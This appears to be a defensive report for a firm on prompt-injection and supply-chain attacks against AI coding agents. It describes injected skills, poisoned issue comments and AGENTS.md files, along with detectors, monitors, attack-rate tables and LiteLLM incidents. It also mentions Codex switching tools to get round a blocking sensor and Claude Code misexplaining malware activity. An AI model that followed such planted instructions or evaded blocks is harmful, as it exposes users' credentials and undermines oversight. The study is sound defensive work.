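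- A third looked for an approved command anywhere in the line. A destructive command passed if the attacker added an approved word in a comment at the end.
- A fourth had approvals switched off by default.

Only two of the eight agents asked the user about every kind of special character that can chain one command to another. An approval step sets out what the operator permits, but even when the operator's rule is sensible, unauthorised commands can run if the harness enforces it badly.

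Lee and colleagues withhold the agents' names and versions because vendors were still working on the reports. They list two issues as fixed with CVE numbers, both in how an agent splits a line into separate commands. Three more duplicated other people's reports, and at least one of these also has a patch. They list the other ten only as "reported". A Brackwater developer therefore can't tell whether the firm's own agent was among the eight agents, or whether its current release still has the flaws.

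Vendors dismissed some further issues as intended behaviour, largely because the user starts the attack by having the agent fetch the page. Lee and colleagues rightly object that users normally search the web and copy projects. The user's request is a poor standard for vendors to apply, because asking an agent to read a page is not consent to follow the instructions on it.

Later releases have not ended such attacks. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reported in July that an attacker could run code on a developer's machine by posting comments on a GitHub issue. The researchers confirmed this in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. These agents decide how much to trust a comment from information about its source. An attacker can falsify that information within the comment and propose a command that looks like a solution to the issue.

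### Add-ons that contain no code

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills* whether a skill, a type of agent add-on, could cause an attack without containing any code. They wrote twelve skills in the style of company policy. Six described a supposed need to send another office the machine's settings, which would include any stored passwords. The other six described fetching text from an address and making it part of the running program. To follow these policies, the agent had to write the harmful code itself.

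The researchers paired each skill with 50 ordinary programming tasks, giving 300 test cases for data theft and 300 for code execution. They repeated these with three models in three harnesses: OpenClaw 2026.3.31, Claude Code 2.1.96 and Codex 0.57.0. They counted an execution only when the fetched code ran in their test environment, and a theft only when the full set of secrets reached their server.

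| Model | Attack | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | Code execution | 39.7% | 5.3% | 46.7% |
| GLM-5 | Code execution | 52.3% | 2.7% | 22.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Code execution | 67.3% | 64.3% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Data theft | 65.0% | 43.7% | 77.7% |
| GLM-5 | Data theft | 56.7% | 37.7% | 63.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Data theft | 28.0% | 42.0% | 38.0% |

Averaged over the harnesses, the code-execution rate was 25.9 per cent for GLM-5, 30.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini and 64.4 per cent for MiniMax-M2.7. The paper's introduction gives a range of 30.56 to 64.44 per cent, which leaves out GLM-5.

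GPT-5.4 mini and GLM-5 ran the attacker's code at low rates in Claude Code, and the more likely reason is that they refused more often in that harness, perhaps because of its instructions. In one refusal that Liu and colleagues reproduce, the model recognised the policy as an attempt to run remote code and stopped. They credit the low rates to Claude Code's restrictions on what code may do, but MiniMax-M2.7 ran the attacker's code in 64.3 per cent of cases in the same harness, so the restrictions can't have been what stopped the other two models.

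The researchers also argue that better-aligned models are more vulnerable because they follow rules more faithfully. The evidence is weak. GPT-5.4 mini had the highest rate of data theft but executed code less than half as often as MiniMax-M2.7, and three models are too few to show a trend. MiniMax-M2.7's lower theft rate isn't reassuring, because in almost half of its cases it contacted the attacker's server but sent incomplete or harmless information.

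Attackers do better when they can test and revise their attacks. In one experiment, another model rewrote the skills from 60 cases that had failed in Claude Code, over five rounds. The best round succeeded in 31.7 per cent of those cases with GLM-5 and 18.3 per cent with GPT-5.4 mini. The rates did not rise steadily, and in the third round they fell to 5 and 1.7 per cent.

Two security scanners flagged none of the twelve original skills, although they caught between 62 and 99.8 per cent of older attacks that contained code. Twelve is a small sample, and a scanner that caught one such skill in ten would still miss all twelve more than a quarter of the time.

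The study starts with the malicious skill already installed, so it doesn't show how often people install one. It also didn't test Claude Code with an Anthropic model. Both Claude Code and Codex have had many releases since the versions tested. Newer versions may do better, but vendors have no single bug to fix, because a harness is supposed to follow the skills its user installs.

For Brackwater, the study is a reason not to treat installing a skill as approving everything written in it. A developer who installs a code-review skill has not authorised it to send passwords to an unknown address. A network rule that blocks unknown addresses would stop both attacks in the study, no matter how harmless the skill's wording seemed.

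### Clean repositories and the Downloads folder

A project can also look harmless and still lead an agent to malware. 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI, demonstrated this with a repository that contained no malicious code for a scanner to find. The agent has to fetch the harmful code from somewhere else or write it, so the project's owner has no malicious file to remove. Falcon Internet's company blog connects Mozilla's disclosure with Miasma, which it says reached 73 of Microsoft's GitHub repositories on June 5. The two are only loosely comparable, because the Miasma commits that SafeDep examined contained the malicious program, which a project's owner can remove.

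The instructions can also be outside a project. On October 22, 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The 13-kilobyte file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, according to *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026). Near the end was an instruction for the agent to set up its tools by installing function-color, a malicious npm package, before starting the user's task. Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, says its product blocked the installation before any code ran. npm has since removed the package.

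Nobody knows how the file reached the computer. Forever Security demonstrated one possible way, in which a web page saves a file to the Downloads folder without the visitor clicking anything. Whoever controls the page chooses the file's name and contents. If someone then starts a coding agent in that folder, the agent reads the file as guidance. The company says about half of its customers start agents there, and it counted more than 1,300 such sessions of Claude Code alone.

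In the company's own tests, Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90 per cent of attempts and Claude Code did so in about half, according to rulestack's *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads*. Coverage of the test gives neither the number of attempts nor the versions, so the difference between the products may be less reliable than it looks. Another security company's work gives some support to the finding about Codex. Waizman (2026), in *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md*, reported in July that Codex's non-interactive mode carried out malicious instructions from a project's AGENTS.md before starting on the user's request.

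Claude Code is now exposed to more of these files. It has read AGENTS.md in folders without a CLAUDE.md since September, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026). Forever Security argues that vendors can't simply patch the weakness, because these tools are designed to read instruction files. That is true of reading the files, but a vendor could make its harness ask the user before following instructions from a folder they have never marked as trusted.

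Brackwater can act without waiting for such a change. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, advises against starting an agent in Downloads or any other folder the user doesn't control. An approved list of packages would give further protection. Installing a new package is normal for a coding agent, and the file presented function-color as preparation for the user's own task, but that package would not have been on the list.

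## How unexpected code execution is detected

Detection means comparing what is observed with what is expected and raising an alarm when the two differ. The observation might be that a program on a Brackwater laptop has read a developer's saved passwords. The expectation can come from a rule Brackwater wrote, a list of known malware, or a record of what the agent did last month.

Sandboxes and approval steps prevent harm by limiting what code can do, even when nobody detects an attack. For example, a sandbox without internet access stops a malicious package from sending passwords out, whereas a detector that only reports alerts the security team after the passwords have been sent. Many products combine detection and prevention by blocking whatever triggers an alert, so every false alarm interrupts somebody's work.

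A detector's quality depends on its detection rate, the share of malicious items it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless items it flags.

Suppose a Brackwater developer has installed a skill for testing date code. The skill tells the agent to install quickdate, a fictional npm package, before running tests. When the agent installs it, the package's install script, setup.js, reads the developer's saved passwords and opens a connection to send them to a stranger. Brackwater could detect this at six points.

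### Inspecting an add-on before installation

A skill scanner reads a skill's instructions and scripts before anyone installs it. Here it would find a line telling the agent to install quickdate. Legitimate skills contain such lines too, and the harmful code is in the package, so the scanner would find little evidence of an attack. It also can't detect changes the skill's author makes after the scan.

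*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested nine scanners in 12 set-ups on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. The researchers generated 3,214 of the malicious skills, keeping only those whose attack worked when a real coding agent loaded them in a sandbox. Another 703 came from public collections. The table covers six of the 12 set-ups.

| Scanner | Malicious skills detected | Harmless skills flagged |
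|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, fixed rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |

The top three detectors use a language model to check whether a skill's actions fit its stated purpose. They catch most attacks but also flag many legitimate skills that install helper programs or request access tokens. The others look for fixed signs of malware, which an attack written in plain English may not contain.

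In the paper's detailed results, Sentry's scanner caught 97.6 per cent of attacks hidden in instructions. This contradicts the claim in the abstract that the strongest scanner's performance collapses on such attacks. AI-Infra-Guard's detection rate did drop, from 99.2 per cent on attacks hidden in code to 74.8 per cent on those hidden in instructions.

VirusTotal did much better on the 703 skills from public collections, catching 87.9 per cent. Two accounts had published 81 per cent of those skills, and most used the same trick, a fake prerequisite that the user or agent had to install first. An antivirus service can do well against a large campaign it already recognises and still miss nearly everything else.

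Results also vary greatly between tests. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined skills from 11 public collections and tested scanners on three of them. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) used 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. Both tested Cisco's scanner without its language model.

| Test of Cisco's scanner | Malicious skills detected | Harmless skills flagged |
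|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | 91% | 55% |

Much of the difference probably comes from the settings each team used. Wang and colleagues gave the scanner only each skill's main text, without its scripts, and counted only findings that it rated high or critical. Truong-Le and colleagues counted a skill as malicious once its number of alerts reached a threshold, which they chose using a separate set of skills. Either result alone would give a buyer a poor idea of what to expect from the scanner.

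A developer's own test can be even more misleading. SkillFortify did very well on the skills Bhardwaj had constructed, but in *MaliciousSkillBench* it caught only 25.3 per cent of the malicious skills and flagged 49.9 per cent of the harmless ones. It did even worse when the researchers left out the skills from Bhardwaj's collection. Scanners also often disagree with each other. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from one marketplace, and three scanners agreed on only 540.

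Running a skill in a sandbox before approving it seems to help detect malicious skills. Truong-Le and colleagues had an agent try out each skill in a sandbox, skip any dangerous step and record what it had skipped. A language model then judged the evidence. The system caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills with five false alarms, while Cisco's scanner with a language model caught the same share with 40 false alarms. The two systems used different models, so the sandbox may not explain the whole difference in false alarms. But in their own system, adding the sandbox evidence raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.85. One trial run can still miss an attack that triggers only on a certain date or during a certain task.

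The main drawback is the time people spend reviewing false alarms. At the rate of Sentry's scanner, 100 benign skills would produce about 23 false alarms. Brackwater could handle that many because its developers don't install skills every hour.

### Intercepting package installs

An interceptor examines a package after the installer requests it and before any of its code runs. It can read the package's name, version, publication date and files. For quickdate, this is the first point where Brackwater could examine the harmful code itself.

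*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 detectors on 6,420 malicious packages and 7,288 popular harmless ones. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Detector | How it works | Malicious packages detected | Harmless packages flagged | Seconds per package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard | A language model compares the code with reports of past attacks | 93.8% | 1.5% | Not given |
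| GuardDog | Rules follow data through the code | 89.9% | 2.5% | 2.6 |
| SocketAI | A language model judges the code alone | 44.4% | 0.7% | 146 |
| Packj, static | Flags any use of sensitive functions | 98.7% | 85.5% | Not given |
| Packj, dynamic | Runs the package and watches it | 95.5% | 63.9% | 17.9 |

Harmless and malicious packages use the same functions to start programs and send data, so flagging every use, as Packj does, produces thousands of false alarms. GuardDog looks for connected steps, such as collecting data from the machine and then sending it out. The test may slightly overstate GuardDog's performance, because the experts who checked the test packages used GuardDog and another tool to find the lines to judge.

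An install script is a simpler clue. In the same study, 81.6 per cent of the malicious packages declared one, compared with only 2.2 per cent of all npm packages, according to earlier research that Guo and colleagues cite. If Brackwater held every new package with an install script for review, it would stop quickdate and most packages like it. Attackers could adapt, as the makers of the Miasma worm did by hiding the trigger in a build file. Most haven't needed to so far, since 80.3 per cent of the malicious packages used no disguise.

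Detectors can also find malicious packages among new uploads. *MalGuard* (2025) describes running a detector on all 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over about five weeks. It flagged 144 packages, and reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious. The number of malicious packages it missed is unknown. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were test demos and six were pranks.

CrowdStrike (2026) announced on September 2 that the sensor it sells for company machines can stop npm and pip installations on Windows, macOS and Linux before any embedded script runs. CrowdStrike says the sensor compares suspicious files with its threat intelligence and quarantines any that match. This check would miss the quickdate package until CrowdStrike learned it was malicious. CrowdStrike has published no detection or false-alarm rate for this feature.

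Customers can also set a minimum age for packages, which requires no knowledge of the attack. The malicious release of Cline was on npm for about eight hours, so a one-day minimum would have kept it off customers' machines. The same rule would delay an urgent security fix by a day unless someone made an exception.

An interceptor does not cover code that arrives by another route, such as a program that the agent downloads directly from a website.

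### Recording which process started which

Operating systems can report each process start, including the program's name, full command, user account and the process that started it. Security products for laptops commonly already collect these records, so they cost little extra. Here, the records would show Claude Code starting a shell, the shell starting npm, and npm starting the JavaScript runtime Node.js to run setup.js. They would not show setup.js reading the passwords, because a program can open a file without starting another program.

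A legitimate package with an install script leaves the same chain of processes, and some legitimate agents leave far more alarming ones. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) describes a week of alarms in June from customers' Windows machines. Among the alarms that coding agents set off in blocking rules, 56.2 per cent, counted by machines, came from rules against credential theft. One common cause was a skill that decrypts the browser's saved data so that the agent can use websites. In another case, Codex tried to download Python from its official site. When the sensor blocked the Windows tool that Codex was using, Codex tried variations and then switched to a second tool, much as a human intruder would.

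Sophos considers most of this activity harmless but doesn't suggest ignoring it, since decrypting saved passwords is risky whoever does it. The article gives proportions but no counts, so readers can't tell how often an agent triggers an alarm or how many of the alarms were false.

Some detectors learn a machine's normal process and file activity and flag departures from it. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, tested five of these on data from two security services at a large technology company, which cover about 5,000 Windows users and 10,000 Linux users. When ordinary activity kept changing, three of the five had false-alarm rates above 23 per cent. The detectors also did poorly when trained on one machine and used on another.

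One reason is that real work varies more than the standard test data. In that data, over 96 per cent of processes did mostly familiar things. On a real machine, only about 65 per cent did, and about 20 per cent did only new things. The study was not specifically about AI agents, but a coding agent that writes new commands for every task is unlikely to be more predictable.

### Tracing system calls

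A system call is a request from a program to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to do something such as open a file, start a process or make a connection. On Linux, eBPF can run small monitoring programs inside the kernel whenever a chosen system call occurs. For quickdate, a trace would show setup.js opening the password file and then connecting to an outside address. The code has to make these calls however the attacker words the skill or disguises the script.

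The trace can also follow an attack after the original process has ended. Suppose setup.js writes a second script and exits, and a scheduled job runs that script an hour later. The second script no longer descends from the agent's process, so a record of process starts would not link it to the agent. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that marks every file an agent's processes write, and then marks any process that reads one. In a test, the monitor reconstructed a chain of this kind that was missing from the agent software's own trace. Workloads took between 0.2 and 3.5 per cent longer with the monitor running. The monitor records causes but does not judge whether they are malicious, so someone still has to specify what behaviour is expected.

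Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, use the user's request to determine what the agent is expected to do. Their system, Argus, turns a request such as "fix the failing test in this folder" into a list of permissions. In this case, the agent may change files in the folder and connect to addresses the operator has approved, such as a package registry. When one of the agent's processes tries to send data elsewhere or change files outside the folder, the kernel pauses the operation. Argus checks it against the list, and a small language model decides the cases the list doesn't settle. If the operation fails the check, Argus stops that process and lets the agent continue.

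Argus would allow the connection to npm's registry. Once setup.js had opened the password file, Argus would treat the process as carrying sensitive data and hold back its connection to the unfamiliar host.

The researchers tested Argus with four models on 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless tasks. They ran each scenario five times and counted the attack as successful if it worked even once. The fourth column is calculated from the two before it.

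| Model | Attacks that succeeded without Argus | Attacks that succeeded with Argus | Reduction | Harmless tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 60% | 0 of 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 50% | 2 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 100% | 0 of 43 |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 35% | 12 of 43 |

The paper's headline figure is an average "defense success rate" of 74.1 per cent, but this counts attacks that the model refused by itself. Claude Opus 4.7 would have scored about 92 per cent without Argus. The reduction in successful attacks is a fairer measure, and it was between 35 and 60 per cent for three of the four models.

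Argus did best on attacks that, like quickdate, ran commands or stole credentials. It did worst when an attack used the same file reads, searches and web requests as the task. None of the attacks meant to shut Argus down succeeded.

Kashyap and colleagues call the overhead "operationally invisible", but the only delay they report is the 21 milliseconds that Argus takes to attach to an agent. They don't report how much it slows the agent afterwards. Argus requires Linux, so Brackwater might use it for its cloud agents but not on Windows laptops. It also can't monitor what a remote MCP server does on the supplier's machine.

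### Watching network connections

Network records show which addresses a machine contacted, when, and how much data it sent. For quickdate, they would show a download from npm's registry and, a second later, an upload to an unfamiliar address. The content is normally encrypted, so Brackwater couldn't tell that the upload contained passwords. Logs from the office network also wouldn't show which program sent it.

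Monitoring the addresses an agent contacts works best when the agent has few reasons to contact new ones. An invoice agent needs only a handful, so any other address is suspicious. A coding agent routinely visits unfamiliar sites, so a new address is a weaker sign of an attack. An attacker can also send data to a familiar address. In the "GitHub MCP exploit", the stolen data went to GitHub, where the agent was supposed to be working.

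Investigators may be unable to tell what happened even with records from several sources. The security company Elastic describes a developer's Mac on which, on July 23, 2026, shells running under Claude Code sent a username and password to a temporary public address. They also made a program on the laptop reachable from the internet and installed a background service to keep it reachable. Attackers do all of these things, but a developer who wanted to check a private dashboard from elsewhere could have had the same commands run, and Elastic did not conclude which explanation was right. It advises security teams not to close such alarms automatically just because a trusted coding agent started the processes.

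Storing connection records usually costs little. Keeping a list of approved addresses takes more work, and decrypting the traffic to inspect it would expose staff's private data to whoever runs the system. It is hard to say how well network records alone would detect attacks on agents. Argus also monitors connections, but its test results combine them with file and process activity.

### Reading the agent's own log

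The harness can log the user's request, each tool call and its result. In this case the log would contain the command to install quickdate, followed by npm's message that it had added one package. It would contain nothing about the passwords, because setup.js isn't a tool and the harness didn't start it directly.

Unlike the system records, the log includes the reason for the command, so Brackwater could trace the installation back to the skill and remove the skill. Without the log, an investigator might delete quickdate but leave the skill in place to install it again.

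A compromised harness could write a false log, and malicious code running under the developer's account may be able to edit a real one. *AgentSight* (2025) describes how to avoid relying on the harness's log by using eBPF to read the messages between the agent and its model from outside the harness, and matching them with system calls. Both kinds of record take few resources to collect, but they are sensitive because they may contain source code, customer data and any password that appeared in a command's output.

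### CrowdStrike's demonstrations

Columbus describes two attacks that CrowdStrike staged at its Fal.Con conference in September 2026 to promote Falcon Guardian, its new product for monitoring agents. CrowdStrike controlled the conditions of both attacks.

In the first, an engineer's Claude Code agent followed a link to a GitHub discussion, where a hidden instruction told it to load a skill and send out the engineer's cloud credentials. CrowdStrike's sensor blocked the transfer, and a search then found 12 agents that had used the same skill.

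In the second, Claude Code installed a plugin from a public repository. The plugin added a local MCP server that stole credentials whenever the agent called a tool. Nobody had manipulated the model, so a product that checked only its prompts would have missed the theft. CrowdStrike said its sensor detected it.

The second attack illustrates well why the agent's own messages aren't enough. But the two attacks are weak evidence about the product, because CrowdStrike, the seller, chose them and knew they would succeed on stage. They don't show how often the product would detect attacks CrowdStrike hadn't prepared for, or how many false alarms the same settings would produce in an ordinary working week.

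### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company larger than Brackwater records 1,000,000 process starts a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 99 per cent of the malicious ones and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the rest. On an average day it produces

- 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 true alarms
- 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms.

The detector is right 99.9 per cent of the time, but only about one alarm in 100 is real. Harmless process starts outnumber attacks so heavily that even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. At ten minutes per alarm, checking one day's alarms would take about 168 hours.

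An inventory could help analysts explain some of the alarms. If it lists the flagged process as the approved test runner in its approved version, an analyst may be able to close the alarm. If the records explained 95 per cent of the false alarms, about 50 would remain, along with the 9.9 true ones. One alarm in six would then be real, and checking them all would take about ten hours.

This result assumes that analysts never dismiss a true alarm because of the inventory, which could easily be wrong. When attackers took over keyv, a firm that had approved the package by name would have found it in its inventory, and an analyst could have closed the alarm about the package's install script. The table shows what happens if analysts also dismiss some true alarms because of the inventory records.

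| False alarms explained | True alarms explained | True alarms left | False alarms left | Share that are real | Attacks missed, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1 in 102 | 0.1 |
| 95% | None | 9.9 | 50 | 1 in 6 | 0.1 |
| 95% | 50% | 5 | 50 | 1 in 11 | 5 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.5 | 50 | 1 in 102 | 9.5 |

In the last row, the inventory does no better than closing 95 per cent of all alarms at random. The analysts would have far fewer alarms to review, but no sign that they were missing nearly every attack.

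The 95 per cent is also an assumption. A filter built by Xiao and colleagues, which did not use an inventory, cut false alarms from about 25 per cent of harmless activity to about 10 per cent, a reduction of 60 per cent. The same reduction here would leave 400 false alarms, and about one alarm in 41 would be real. The detector's false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent is also far lower than most rates that researchers measured on process histories and skills.

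A rate that low is more realistic for packages, and a larger share of the alarms is real because malicious packages are more common. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) set a detector to a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent and ran it on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. It found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day and raised 2.18 false alarms, so more than half of its alarms were real. At least one package in 1,000 was malicious, compared with one process start in 100,000 in the example. Even so, PyPI had dropped an earlier scanning trial after two years because of the number of false alarms.

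GuardDog would raise about 70 false alarms a month, or three or four each working day, if it checked the 2,800 packages a month that Bloom's lower estimate implies for Brackwater's laptops. It would raise fewer if Brackwater checked each package version only once.

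## Whether an inventory helps detect an attack

An inventory can help analysts explain alarms, but it is also tempting to expect it to reveal attacks by itself. The reasoning is that an attacker who changes an agent makes it differ from its record, so the firm only has to compare the two. This works only if five conditions hold:

1. The firm can list its agents.
2. The list is correct at the moment of the attack.
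3. The attack changes something that the list records.
4. A difference from the list deserves an alarm.
5. Someone acts on the alarm in time.

Even if each of the five conditions held in 90 per cent of attacks, independently of the others, all five would hold in only 59 per cent (0.9⁵) of attacks. Nobody has measured the real figures, and some conditions are much less likely to hold than others.

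### Keeping the list complete and current

The Cloud Security Alliance's survey suggests that most firms probably fail the first condition for at least one agent, and an attack can easily come through an unlisted agent. But an incomplete inventory is still useful for the agents it lists. If someone tampered with Brackwater's invoice agent, a comparison could reveal it even though the analyst's email script is missing from the inventory. However, a clean comparison wouldn't prove that no agent was affected.

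Keeping the list current is harder, because agents change faster than most firms are likely to check them. If a firm checks a machine at intervals of *T*, a component that arrives at a random moment and stays for a shorter time *d* has a *d* / *T* chance of being caught. A daily check would catch a component that stays for three hours one time in eight. A build job that installs packages, runs for four minutes and deletes everything would escape an hourly check 14 times out of 15.

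Brackwater can avoid this by recording changes as they happen. Each time an agent starts or loads something new, the harness or installer adds a line to a dated history. The line can be short because the version hash stands for the whole list of components, and Brackwater stores each list only once. If forty coding agents each start ten times a day and a line takes 200 bytes, the history grows by about 29 megabytes a year. The hashes have to come from the files themselves, since Plugin4Shell could make a harness report a commit it had not installed.

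Hosted parts can change without Brackwater seeing anything, even with a dated history, so detecting an attack on them is mostly up to the supplier. The inventory does list the token that a remote server holds, so Brackwater can cancel it as soon as the supplier reports a problem.

### Attacks that match the record

Some attacks change nothing that an inventory normally lists. For example, a hidden instruction to refund ten orders leaves every component of the support agent unchanged. Brackwater could also record which addresses each agent may contact, but it would need a monitor to detect connections to any other address. Dutta and Moharir do not assume that their format prevents attacks by itself, and they do not offer it as a replacement for execution logs.

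Malicious components that the firm has approved are a more serious problem. LiteLLM is an open-source library and server that lets programs use models from many providers. Its maintainers' incident reports say that on October 21, 2026, their own release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0. A firm that accepted the update would have recorded its hash as the new expected value. Every later comparison would have passed until somebody removed the malware, which would have changed the hash and raised the first alarm.

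A minimum age for packages would have kept out version 1.107.0, which was on PyPI for under two hours. PyPI's *LiteLLM/Telnyx supply-chain attacks, with guidance* (2026), a report on an earlier attack, gives three days as an example. But a delay works only if somebody else finds the malware before it ends, and the installer enforces the delay, not the inventory. The objection therefore largely stands. An inventory compares an agent with what the firm approved, so it can't show that the approval was a mistake.

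Most differences from the record are harmless updates, so if every difference raised an alarm, most alarms would be false, as with process starts. False alarms are less of a problem for agents that rarely change. Brackwater's developers release the invoice agent themselves, so a change to its files on a day without a release is worth investigating immediately. For the coding agent, Brackwater could limit alarms to a few fields, such as a new MCP server or a wider permission.

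### Acting in time

Even if an alarm comes after malware has sent out a password, which can take only minutes, the firm may still have time to replace the password before anyone uses it. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the October attacker was trying out stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of uploading the malicious release. A firm could have made its stolen credentials useless by replacing them sooner, but it would have needed to know quickly which agents had loaded the release and which credentials those agents could reach.

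### Whether an inventory helps intruders

An inventory could also make an attack worse. An intruder who read Brackwater's record would see at once how a false note in the invoice agent's memory could redirect a payment, something that could take days to work out without the record.

Brackwater can limit who reads the record. CISA accepts access controls on SBOMs, as long as they don't keep the data from authorised people or trusted security tools. The record should also name credentials without containing them. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the malware in the October attack copied the keys for model providers from the database of LiteLLM's server. An inventory full of working keys would be just as attractive to attackers. Agents should be able to add lines to the history but not edit old ones, or an intruder could erase the evidence.

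With these limits, keeping an inventory is probably worth the risk, because malware on a developer's laptop can read the settings and passwords there without one.

### A release that was malicious for three hours

In *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, Neely (2026) asks whether a firm hit by such an attack could list the systems that had used the component and the keys it would need to change. A list of what is installed now may not be enough to answer this.

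Suppose the free MCP server on Brackwater's laptops depends on tablekit, an invented package. The server starts with each coding agent session and fetches the newest version of tablekit. At 10:00 an attacker publishes a malicious version, 4.2.1. The registry withdraws it at 13:00, and sessions started after that fetch 4.2.0 again.

Brackwater hears about the attack and scans its laptops at 15:00. Every developer has opened a new session since 13:00, so the scan finds only version 4.2.0. The dated history, however, shows that 38 of the forty agents loaded 4.2.1. The other two developers had started work after lunch. Five lines of the history might look like this:

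| Time | Agent | Version of tablekit | Hash | Credentials within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:12 | Coding agent, laptop 7 | 4.2.0 | 51c8… | Laptop 7's own, and the shared ones |
| 10:26 | Coding agent, laptop 7 | 4.2.1 | e09b… | Laptop 7's own, and the shared ones |
| 11:48 | Coding agent, laptop 23 | 4.2.1 | e09b… | Laptop 23's own, and the shared ones |
| 13:35 | Coding agent, laptop 7 | 4.2.0 | 51c8… | Laptop 7's own, and the shared ones |
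| 14:10 | Coding agent, laptop 31 | 4.2.0 | 51c8… | Laptop 31's own, and the shared ones |

Each line has the form (*t*, *h*, *a*, *C*): at time *t*, agent *a* loaded a file with hash *h* while it could reach the set of credentials *C*. If *B* is the set of hashes of malicious files, Brackwater needs two results:

affected agents = every *a* on a line where *h* is in *B*

credentials to replace = the union of *C* over the same lines.

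The union counts each credential once. If every laptop has three credentials of its own and six that all the developers share, the 38 agents could reach 38 × 3 + 6 = 120 different credentials. Adding up the 38 separate lists would give 342.

Each of the four fields is necessary:

- **Hash:** Names and version labels can stay the same while the files change. In October, container images (packaged copies of LiteLLM's server) carried movable labels such as "latest" and "main-stable". Cornelißen reports that these labels pointed to malicious images for almost an hour after PyPI had stopped offering the package. An inventory that recorded only "latest" would have looked the same before, during and after the attack.
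- **Agent:** Without it, Brackwater would know that malware had run somewhere but not which laptops to clean.
- **Credentials within reach:** Without them, Brackwater would have to replace every credential it has or guess. The list has to include everything that the developer's account can open, even if the agent never uses it.
- **Time:** This determines which credentials existed when the malware ran and where in the logs to look for misuse. If nobody has published the malicious hash, the time is also the only way to narrow the search.

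Brackwater must keep the history for at least as long as malware might go unnoticed. Three hours is a short time for a malicious release to last, and a less noticeable one could last for months.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

Attackers had also compromised LiteLLM seven months before the October incident. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company, believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used while building its releases. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to one version, and ran it in an environment that contained the passwords for publishing LiteLLM. A compromised copy of Trivy gave the attackers those passwords, and they uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI.

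An engineer at FutureSearch, a company that had used LiteLLM in one of its MCP servers, was the first to report the malware. The times below come mainly from LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) and FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026). The quarantine time is calculated from PyPI's report, and the last line comes from a copy of the advisory published by Openwall (2026).

| Time on March 24 (UTC) | Event |
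|---|---|
| 10:39 | The attackers upload version 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | They upload version 1.82.8 |
| 10:58 | The engineer's laptop fetches 1.82.8 |
| 11:09 | The engineer forces the frozen laptop to restart |
| 11:40 | Claude Code finds the malicious file |
| 11:58 | The engineer confirms that PyPI still offers it, and emails PyPI |
| 12:02 | FutureSearch publishes a warning |
| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines the package |
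| 16:15 | The Python advisory database publishes PYSEC-2026-2 |

The malware reached the laptop without prompt injection. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* explains that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, automatically started an old and mostly deprecated MCP server. Cursor launched it with uvx, which downloads a server's packages and then runs the server. The server needed LiteLLM but did not specify a version, so uvx fetched the newest one, which was six minutes old.

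The engineer noticed the attack because the malware had a bug. It installed a file that Python runs at startup, and that file started Python again, so each copy launched another. About 11,000 processes brought the laptop to a halt. Without the bug, the malware could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

The engineer asked Claude Code to investigate. Its first explanation was that the strange encoded commands were its own normal way of running Python and probably came from a session stuck in a loop. The engineer didn't believe this and kept asking. An inventory that listed Claude Code as an approved agent could have made the wrong explanation more convincing.

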